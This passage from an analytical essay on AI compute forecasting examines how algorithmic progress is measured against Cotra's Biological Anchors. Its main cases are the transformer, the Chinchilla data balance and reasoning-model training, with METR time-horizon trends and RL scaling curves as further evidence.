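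The best data came from Paul Christiano's comparison of chess programs, which appears in *Biological Anchors*. He compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with Stockfish 8, a modern engine. He avoided versions that use neural networks so that the comparison would cover only computation during play, not development. Modern software would have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the computation Fritz used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. Software looked much more important when Christiano asked what it would take to reach the standard of 2015, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance."

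A fifty-fold reduction over twenty years means that the computation required halved every three and a half years, a little slower than Cotra assumed. Chess therefore supports a steady rate of progress for results the old software had already achieved, but supports Yudkowsky's view for results it had not. The 2015 comparison is more relevant to the forecast, which concerns a result nobody has achieved. Shulman argued that new algorithms also work badly on old hardware, and took this as evidence that much software work consists of adapting to new hardware. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, replied that modern Stockfish beats older engines on equal resources, except on computers too old to have enough memory to load it.

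Jacob Cannell thought Yudkowsky's best point was that the forecast extended existing models without allowing for scaling itself to improve through a larger exponent. Yudkowsky had also argued that much more efficient methods must exist because the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, but Cannell thought that figure was wrong. Their disagreement over the figure matters for how far the computation requirement could eventually fall, but it does not affect the fifty-times objection.

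The replies weaken the objection as a reason to abandon compute-based forecasts. But they don't restore the idea that a single rate can convert between old and new methods, and Xu and Christiano both more or less concede that this idea fails once an old method stops scaling.

### If brute force counts as a method

A more general defence of the halving is that every invention saves computation, because some very slow procedure could always have done the same job. *Biological Anchors* gives several examples. Someone with no idea how to build an AI could rerun evolution until it produced something intelligent. A Go program could search every possible game. Someone who knew even less could run AIXI, a theoretical design that is guaranteed to do extremely well if it has infinite computation. On this view, research is the search for ways to do things that are already possible with less computation,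 and Cotra's model already accounts for it.

The same essay parodies the argument with a Victorian scientist who predicts spaceships by extrapolating the size of ocean liners. When someone objects that ships do not fly, the scientist replies that people could always stand a long enough ship on its end and climb it into space, and that engineers are merely looking for a more efficient way.

Go shows the problem with using this argument for forecasting. The board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white, so there are at most about 10¹⁷² arrangements of stones. Suppose a brute-force search visits each arrangement once and uses one FLOP per visit. If algorithmic progress halved the computation required every two years, almost a thousand years would pass before the search needed only 10²⁵ FLOP. AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016, less than eighty years after the first electronic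 computers. Its gain over brute force was finite, but extrapolating a steady rate like this one would not have predicted anything close to the right date.

Brute force also needs a way to recognise success. In Go, the rules determine who has won. In image recognition, a program can test every possible classifier against the available labelled photographs, but many classifiers will fit those photographs and fail on new ones, and extra computation does not supply more labels. Rerunning evolution requires an environment that selects for intelligence. AIXI fails at an earlier step because it needs infinite computation, which leaves no finite baseline for calculating a saving.

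A forecaster who counts brute force as a 2020 method should assign almost no probability to the residual. Cotra came close to this position by including the evolution anchor, but she still reserved 10% of her probability for requirements above all the anchors. A forecaster who rejects brute force has to explain which slow procedures count as existing methods.

Yudkowsky offered a version of this argument himself, although he regarded it as a way of getting a slightly better answer from mistaken premises. In his example, the known method that needed the least computation to build a general intelligence on an unlimited computer in 1960 was an evolutionary contest between programs, at about 10⁴³ operations. By 2020, gradient descent had reduced this by ten orders of magnitude, equivalent to a halving every 1.8 years, which is slightly faster than Cotra's range. Changes of paradigm can therefore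 add up to a roughly steady rate over a long enough period. But nobody in 1960 could have used that average to predict when gradient descent would start to work on large networks, and thirty years is a short period over which to rely on it.

New paradigms can also need more computation. Yudkowsky observed that deep learning uses far more computation than earlier hand-written search programs, but requires less labour and, more importantly, less knowledge from programmers. The compute-equivalent gain doesn't account for knowledge, so it can make such a method look worse than its predecessors on small problems.

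### Five possible boundaries

A forecaster who wants to keep both the halving and the residual needs a rule for sorting inventions between them. The simplest rule counts an invention as steady progress if its gain over the old method is finite. This follows from the definition and gives the residual a clear meaning. But the classification depends on the target, as the chess engines show, and on the choice of old method. If brute force is allowed as the old method, almost every invention counts as steady progress. The rule also counts an 840-million-fold gain as part of the steady halving, although a gain that large would take about sixty years to accumulate at one halving every two years.

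A stricter rule requires the gain to be the same at every scale, because a fixed halving time correctly represents only that kind of improvement. Checking this requires training the old method at large scale, which developers have little reason to pay for once they have a better one. The size of the gain doesn't matter under this rule. An invention that saved a constant factor of a billion would count as steady progress, but a small adjustment whose benefit rose with scale from 1% to 2% would not.

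Forecasters could instead ask whether past trends predicted the improvement. This fits how Cotra used her data, because the ImageNet trend already included new designs. However, it is hard to know which trend to use. Yudkowsky expected that someone in 2040 would say everything since 2020 had happened on trend, but that nobody in 2020 could know which trend that person would pick. Writing the trend down in advance would prevent forecasters from picking it in hindsight, but they would still have to decide which method to measure from. The same record can show a doubling every two years against one baseline and no progress against another.

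Cotra's own rule is whether a good team could have built the method within a few years. It is the only one of the five rules based on what developers could do, and it allows for ordinary invention. She wrote that she had spent about ten hours on the definition and still found it convoluted. Nobody can observe what the imaginary team would have done, and the answer depends on who is in it. Yudkowsky thought only a handful of leading neural-network researchers could have foreseen the move to gradient descent. A team with one of them might have needed much less computation than an equally large team without one.

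The remaining candidate is descent, which counts an invention as steady progress if it grew out of existing methods and tools. People usually mean something like this when they talk about paradigms, and the history is often easy to check, but descent is a poor guide to how much computation an invention will require. Yudkowsky placed improved mixture-of-experts techniques, which train smaller networks and combine them, "very much within the deep learning paradigm". He still thought that a change this small could overturn Cotra's calculation if it saved computation much faster than a halving every two years. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, by contrast, would not descend from deep learning, but it could use the chips, money and engineers that deep learning had attracted.

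These rules give different answers even for deep learning itself, judged as an improvement on the image-recognition methods of 2006:

| Rule for steady progress | Does deep learning qualify? |
|---|---|
| It has a finite gain over the old method | Probably not, if support vector machines could never match it on the same data |
| Its gain is the same at every scale | No, because the older methods stopped benefiting from extra computation |
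| Past trends predicted it | Only with a trend chosen in hindsight, on Yudkowsky's account |
| A good team could have built it within a few years | Possibly, since AlexNet appeared six years later without an unlimited budget |
| It descends from existing methods and tools | Yes, since neural networks and gradient descent were both already in use |

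## Transformers and scaling laws as tests of the boundary

Language models are better test cases than deep learning as a whole, because researchers have estimated how much computation particular changes saved. In 2017, before Cotra's 2020 baseline, the transformer began to replace recurrent networks. In 2022, after the baseline, a new scaling law changed how developers divide computation between a larger model and more text.

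### From recurrent networks to transformers

A recurrent network reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates an internal memory after each. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that learns what to keep in this memory and what to discard. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a text of a thousand tokens takes a thousand steps in a row, however many chips the developer has.

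A transformer instead compares tokens with one another directly, through an operation called self-attention. It can process a whole training text at once, which lets developers spread the work over many chips, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives this overhead as the reason LSTMs can be more efficient at small scales.

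The transformer design appeared in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The larger of the paper's two transformers trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat every earlier system at translating English into German. By 2020 transformers were standard, and Cotra included them in her baseline. She estimated how many parameters a transformative model would have by imagining scaled-up versions of the largest networks of the time, and gave transformers as her example.

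A forecaster who built the same model in 2016 would have started from recurrent networks. With Cotra's allowance of two to five years of research, the 2016 requirement would have covered anything that a good effort could produce by some point between 2018 and 2021. That includes the transformer, which arrived in 2017. But the forecaster could not have known how efficient it would be, and would have had to estimate the requirement from the networks that existed in 2016. The estimate would therefore have left out the transformer even though the definition included it, and the transformer would have looked like algorithmic progress when it appeared.

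The steady halving could have absorbed a small surprise of this kind, so it matters how large the saving was.

### Training both kinds of network

The most direct evidence comes from the November 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on the same collection of web pages and tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each design. The models were tiny (the transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters), and the final experiments took three days on eight chips.

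To match the error that a modern transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation, and to match a lower error it needed 29 times as much. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extending the curves to the levels of computation used in 2017 gives a roughly 77-fold saving. At Cotra's pace, with the computation needed halving every two to three years, a saving that large would take 13 to 19 years.

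They then added up the sources of progress between 2012 and 2023, using a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the endpoint:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Does the gain grow with scale? | Share of total progress, counted in halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | Yes | 72% |
| New balance of model size and data | 3.7 | Yes | 16% |
| Other improvements they counted | 2.6 | They assume not | 12% |
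| All together | 3,360 | | 100% |

The last group includes refinements to the transformer's internal design. Gundlach and colleagues measured these by building a "retro" transformer with four later improvements removed. Together the four saved only a factor of 1.33, although their separate savings multiply to 3.55. The retro version had almost the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089, so these refinements shifted the curve without changing its slope much.

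On this account, developers who never trained large models saw much less progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's new algorithms might have given about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. Most of the 3,360-fold gain is available only to developers who can afford large training runs.

The total is sensitive to small changes in the slopes. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. The study's abstract gives 6,930 for the same period, but its discussion gives 3,360. Across the range tested, the transformer and the new balance still account for most of the progress.

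### Estimates from published results

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) instead used other people's results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, just under half of them transformers. They fitted a formula that relates each model's error to its size, its training data and its year of publication, with a separate term that allowed transformers to have lower error than other designs. The estimated advantage was equivalent to 7.2 times as much computation, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

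Their formula makes it hard to detect a gain that grows with scale, because it gives transformers and older networks the same exponents. As a result, its estimate of the gain rises only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with varying exponents, which predicted held-out results nearly as well, so their data can't establish whether the gain is constant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, similarly had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale, and assumes that it doesn't.

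Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut training compute by a factor of 20 to 50, based on figures in *Attention Is All You Need*. In one comparison, the best earlier system used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a ratio of about 23. In the other, the larger transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to perform about as well as a group of convolutional networks that used 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 52. Convolutional networks are not recurrent, so the second figure doesn't measure the switch from LSTMs. It is also inflated, because a group of models takes several times as much compute to train as one of its members and usually performs only a little better.

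| Estimate | What it compares | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, easier error level | Modern transformer and LSTM on web text | 7.9 |
| Same study, harder error level | Modern transformer and LSTM on web text | 29 |
| Same study, extended to 2017 scale | Transformer and LSTM | about 77 |
| Ho and colleagues | Transformers and all other designs, 2012–2023 | 7.2 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation systems from 2017 and 2014 | 61 |
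| Sanderson and colleagues | Transformers and the best earlier translation systems | 20–50 |

Ho and colleagues also quote the 61-fold figure from Hernandez and Brown, but their own estimate is about an eighth of that. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they use different tasks, different scales and different older systems for comparison. If the gain grows with computation, it also has no single value.

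### How well the growing gain holds up

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Applying the result to the largest recent models therefore requires extrapolating it by five orders of magnitude or more, and the slope could change over that range. This is a serious objection to the 352-fold figure but a weaker one to the 77-fold figure, because the 2017 transformers used only about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

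Better tuning might also help the LSTM. Developers spent years learning to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) describes a recurrent translation system, updated with recent techniques, that slightly outperformed the larger version of the transformer. It had about as many parameters and needed fewer operations per pass. Some of the transformer's advantage in 2017 therefore probably came from comparing it with recurrent networks that nobody had updated.

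Earlier research on slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs, and a study of translation that found little difference between pure transformers and hybrids of the two designs. Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments may also have favoured the LSTM because the models read only 128 tokens at a time. Ho and colleagues note that transformers may be better suited to long texts, and that tests with more than a thousand tokens might show a larger gain.

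The rise from 7.9 to 29 within one set of experiments is fairly good evidence that the gain grows over that range. How far it continues to grow is much less certain.

Forethought's 2026 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes the assumption that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, save a constant factor of two. It cites two studies, one of which puts the gain at a factor of 7 for 10²² FLOP and the other at a factor of 20 for 10²⁰ FLOP. Despite their different estimates, both studies find that the gain grows with computation. Such models already existed in 2020, and Cotra mentions one of them, GShard, as an exception to her usual ratio of computation to parameters. The technique was therefore in her baseline, although most of its benefit came later, when developers trained larger models.

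Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared transformer recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, but did not train LSTMs. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 over the six years, and better data reduced it by a factor of 12. The factor for recipes supports the view that refinements after the transformer have been modest at a fixed scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes much less improvement to shared algorithmic progress, a factor of 7.5, than to the nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute at the frontier.

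The factor of 12 is hard to apply to Cotra's forecast because her 2020 requirement already assumes that researchers have all the data they need. If that assumption covers well-chosen data, the requirement already reflects part of the saving, and a forecaster who also adds the full saving to algorithmic progress counts that part twice.

Patel and Han think efficiency may be the wrong way to value much of the research on model design. Many changes keep training from failing or becoming impractically slow as models and computer clusters grow. One example is the transformer's ability to process a text all at once. Neither a count of FLOP nor Cotra's baseline captures this advantage, because the baseline assumes computers fast enough for whatever training run the anchor requires. In her framework, an LSTM that would take centuries to train on real chips could still count as a method that works.

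### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Training a transformer takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so doubling the parameters means halving the text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured very large models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should use far more text per parameter. Their result is named after Chinchilla, a model they trained this way. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

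Gundlach and colleagues reproduce the formula that Hoffmann's group fitted:

reducible error = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The first term is the error from the model being too small, and the second is the error from too little text. The best balance for a given budget minimises the sum of the two terms.

For a budget of 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's law gives about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, with a reducible error of 0.10 + 0.44 = 0.54. The formula's best balance is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, which is even more text than under the rule of thumb, and the error is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. With the better balance, a developer could have reached 0.54 using 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the gain is a factor of 3.4.

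This gain also depends on scale. By the same calculation, the two balances are equally good at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the gain rises from 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 18 at 10²⁴. Ho and colleagues get a narrower range, from 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 to 4 for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, treats Kaplan's balance as the one big mistake in an otherwise well-tuned method. It suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it meant paying for a series of large runs.

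Cotra's training formula also assumes a balance between model size and data, with the number of samples growing as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. The exponent is about 0.37 under Kaplan's recommendation and 1 under Chinchilla's constant 20 tokens per parameter. Hers lies between the two, so the Chinchilla result overturned her assumption less completely than it did developers' training practice.

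### Counting the same finding twice

A forecaster who learned of the Chinchilla result in 2022 could record it in either of two places in the forecast. Suppose the forecast assumed the old balance between model size and training data and put the 2020 requirement at 10³¹ FLOP, and that the new balance reaches the same result with a quarter of the computation.

The forecaster could treat the new balance as a more efficient method that appeared in 2022. On that view, the 2020 requirement stays at 10³¹ FLOP, and algorithms have since improved fourfold. Or the forecaster could reason that the new balance needed no new kind of network, and that anyone in 2020 with enough computation to run the experiments would have found it. On that view, the 2020 requirement was always 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the original figure was a mistake.

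| Where the forecaster records the finding | 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Algorithmic gain since 2020 | Computation still needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a cheaper method | 10³¹ | 4 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| As a corrected requirement | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 1 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| As both | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 4 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ |

Either of the first two entries alone gives the right answer, but using both makes the requirement a quarter of what it should be. At the forecast's pace for the 2030s, about 1.4 doublings of effective compute a year, that error would make the date almost a year and a half too early.

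This mistake is easier to make when the requirement and the rate of progress come from different sources. A forecaster might update the requirement to reflect the best current training methods, then take the halving time from a historical study that covers 2022. The study's data include the fourfold saving, so the forecaster counts it twice, once in the requirement and again in the rate.

The transformer can cause a much larger error of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger. Cotra's 2020 requirement already assumes transformers, so on these estimates the true algorithmic gain over that baseline by 2030 might be close to nothing. A forecaster who applied the 63% rate to the requirement would instead predict a 130-fold gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that the rate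 Ho and colleagues estimated comes mostly from measuring one old invention at ever larger scales.

How much this criticism lowers the measured rate depends on the slopes, which are uncertain. Forethought roughly estimates the effect using earlier figures from the Gundlach study. With the historical growth in computation, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is about 21,400-fold. If computation had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been about 155-fold, still mostly from the switch to transformers.

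### A correction that raises the requirement

In Cotra's formula, the Chinchilla result can raise or lower the requirement. Her neural-network anchors combine a brain-sized model of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters with 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, or about two per parameter. If each token counts as one sample, Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter raises the number of samples to 6 × 10¹⁵ and increases the requirement about ninefold.

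But if the aim is to match the performance of the model Cotra described, a smaller model is enough. If Hoffmann's formula holds at this scale, a model with about 10¹³ parameters, a thirtieth of the original size, would reach the same error with five times as much data and about a sixth of the computation. The exact figures are unreliable because the formula comes from far smaller models, but matching performance still lowers the compute requirement, whereas keeping the original size raises it.

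Which one is right depends on how we interpret the brain comparison. If a transformative model must be about as large as a brain, then by the new rule Cotra allowed too little data for it. If brain size only indicates how well such a model must perform, the new rule offers a way to reach that performance with less compute. Cotra's approach fits the first reading better, because her anchor sets the size directly. But a forecaster who raises the requirement ninefold for this reason shouldn't then subtract the Chinchilla saving as algorithmic progress, because that saving comes from training a smaller model.

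Cotra's estimate was wide enough to include a ninefold error in the data requirement. The bigger problem is that the forecast has no fixed way to account for Hoffmann's result, even though that result is a measured fact about transformers. Even the direction of the result's effect on the forecast depends on an assumption about brains.

### The two cases under the five rules

The five candidate rules for steady progress give the following answers. The transformer is judged from 2016 and the Chinchilla balance from 2020.

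| Rule for steady progress | Transformer | Chinchilla balance |
|---|---|---|
| It has a finite gain over the old method | Yes, provided that LSTMs keep improving at larger scales | Yes |
| Its gain is the same at every scale | Probably not, since the measured gain rose from 7.9 to 29 | No, since the gain is about 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 3.4 at 10²² |
| Past trends predicted it | No, since the ImageNet trend gave less than a twofold gain per year | Roughly, since the same trend gave almost threefold in two years |
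| A good team could have built it within a few years | Yes, one did so within a year | Yes, one did so within two years |
| It descends from existing methods and tools | Yes, since it is a neural network trained by gradient descent | Yes, since only the size of the model and the amount of text changed |

The rules differ most on the second row. The Chinchilla balance fails the test that a routine improvement should give a constant gain at every scale, even though it introduced no new technique and a developer could have adopted it by changing two numbers in a training plan. The four refinements that Gundlach and colleagues removed from their retro transformer come close to passing, although each of them changed the method itself. Whether a gain grows with scale is therefore a poor guide to whether researchers have changed paradigm.

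The trend rule separates the two cases only because of how it measures them. The transformer's 77-fold gain is far above the ImageNet trend. Ho and colleagues' 7.2-fold estimate is much closer, though still several times the gain that trend gives for one year. A forecaster who used the translation results as the trend would find the transformer unsurprising, because the transformer produced most of that trend.

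The rules about teams and descent both accept the two changes, but they put them in different parts of the forecast. Cotra's definition includes a method in the compute requirement from the start if a good team could have built it within a few years. Under the descent rule, a method that builds on existing ones could just as well be part of the requirement's halving over time. The choice would have made a large difference to a forecaster in 2016. If the forecaster had known the transformer's later value, including it in the requirement would have lowered the requirement at once by a factor of 77 or more. Leaving it to the halving, at Cotra's pace, would have delayed a saving of that size until some time between 2029 and 2035.

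## Reasoning training as a test of the boundary

The transformer and the Chinchilla balance both changed pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Reasoning training comes afterwards and teaches the model to work through long chains of steps before it answers. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to rewards for its own attempts. OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, an early version of o1 reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors on coding problems from the website Codeforces, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, reached the 11th.

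### How developers train a reasoning model

Developers start with a pretrained language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known solution or programming tasks with tests. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, automatic checking means that the reward no longer has to depend on people's opinions of each answer. The following round of training uses the settings of Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, whose main experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters:

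1. The model attempts each of 48 problems 16 times. In each attempt it can write up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the average reward for that problem. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each of those scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. An update to the parameters makes the tokens in the above-average attempts more likely and those in the others less likely.

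Their longest run repeated this kind of update about 7,400 times. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly favour sound reasoning, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out. The model also learns nothing from a problem on which all 16 attempts fail, because the attempts all get the same score.

Reasoning models use more computation to answer because they generate more tokens, and each token takes another pass through the network. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning on "extended thinking" multiplies that by another 10 to 20, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

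Reasoning training used little compute at first. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then used over ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.

### What the 2020 report had sketched

Most of these ingredients appear in Cotra's report. She described an automated customer-service agent that starts as a language model trained on internet text. Developers would fine-tune it on call transcripts, then improve it by reinforcement learning from people's ratings. For programming, she suggested rewards based on whether code runs and whether it passes unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's behaviour. A version of the model might write some of those tests.

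She also described training on chains of reasoning. A model could learn the short steps people use in explicit verbal thinking, and developers could chain many of these steps together to reach a difficult decision. The model would then learn to imitate the result of this slow process directly. Her examples included the Expert Iteration algorithm and DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero.

This is good evidence of continuity, though the sketches are not a prediction of o1. Cotra offered the first two as examples of useful work that short-horizon models could do, probably more than 5% of economically valuable labour. She listed chained reasoning as one of several ways to reduce the horizon length, and did not estimate how much computation it would save.

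### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reasoning training only draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, it looks like a finishing step for an existing method that takes little compute. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the average share of problems it solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged when k is large, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

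Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original model often overtakes the trained one on pass@k when k is large. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on most mathematics tests, using models with 12 and 14 billion parameters. But training their Qwen model on mathematics improved its results on BoxNet, a planning task, raising pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

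They also compared the Qwen model's strategies before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same problem. The original model might have used some of those strategies if given more attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k, so even the BoxNet result does not require a new strategy.

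Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the change from reinforcement learning can be surprisingly small. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the answers, substituting the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the original model to begin its answers with "Alright" recovered 35%.

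This result does not show that the training taught the model little, because changing a few tokens can redirect everything that follows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by making the steps of a solution more reliable. A model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. The original model could already do each step some of the time, but it could not have produced the whole proof in any realistic number of attempts.

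For a forecaster, this dispute resembles the one over old algorithms that stop improving. Suppose a program can recognise the right answer to a problem. If the original model solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model once in ten, training has cut the computation needed at run time by a factor of 100. If the original model would never solve it, no number of extra attempts could replace the training. The experiments suggest that the savings are mostly finite, but they provide little evidence about what much longer training does to a large model, because they used small models and short training. Cheng and colleagues' main comparisons used only 200 updates.

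### The change of slope in 2024

The main evidence for a break comes from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. This measure is different from Cotra's horizon length, which describes training.

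METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times for the original set of tasks and for an expanded one:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks | Growth per year at the expanded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the first row of the expanded series reuses those models' old scores. The choice of tasks affects the slope. The new task set lowered the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.

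Other measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve fit four measures. On three, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the reasoning line showing an initial jump and then a slope two to three times as steep. The fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers had been training for. According to Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on its general index of capabilities, compared with six for other models.

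*General capability* compares those points to IQ points, whose spacing depends on modelling assumptions, so an increase from six points a year to 14 does not mean that AI's underlying capability improved more than twice as fast.

The date of the break is a bigger problem for attributing it to reasoning training. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum analysis, repeatedly removed some of the models and fitted two joined lines to the rest. The median break was in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and several models without long chains of reasoning were already on the faster line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also puts the break in April 2024 on its own index, but in October 2024 on METR's measure. Commenters on the forum analysis suggested that developers had begun using reinforcement learning on programming tasks before o1, or had better training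 data. Reasoning training probably explains part of the change, because separate lines for models with and without long reasoning also fit well, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The faster pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of spending. The arithmetic supports this. If a developer starts by spending 3.75% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, as DeepSeek did, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total training bill by about a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 3.5.

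Growth in time horizons showed no sign of slowing by the spring of 2026. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, and the website Globaia reports a longest time horizon of roughly 17 hours for April 2026. If both figures are accurate, the longest time horizon doubled about every three months. However, METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

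### Scaling curves with a ceiling

Reinforcement learning also seems to scale differently from pretraining. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of problems a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the value of C at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. A is the highest success rate that further training can reach for that model, method and set of problems. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted the second half closely.

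A success rate cannot go above 100%, so some flattening is inevitable and would not by itself indicate a new paradigm. But the best method in the study had a ceiling of only 61%. The ceiling also depended on the details of the method. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

This is a problem for a forecast that treats every improvement as a reduction in the computation needed. If the target is 55%, the less precise version never reaches it, so the compute-equivalent gain from a change in rounding has no finite value. The curve might not hold that far out, though. When Cheng and colleagues extended two runs to almost twice the computation used for fitting, one flattened as this formula predicts, while the other kept rising in line with the logarithm of computation. A larger model can also have a higher ceiling, which gives developers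 another way to reach the target.

### How much pretraining it replaces

Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training directly. It fitted a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models to their pretraining compute, then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

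At Cotra's pace of algorithmic progress, a tenfold saving would take between seven and ten years. Epoch AI thought the saving was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these tests. That is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 7.2-fold gain from the transformer, but not with the much larger figures from Gundlach and colleagues.

The gain from reasoning varied widely around the central value of 10. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, which corresponds to a gain of one. The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI also had to guess which models were the same apart from their reasoning training, and its curves did not separate out improvements in pretraining.

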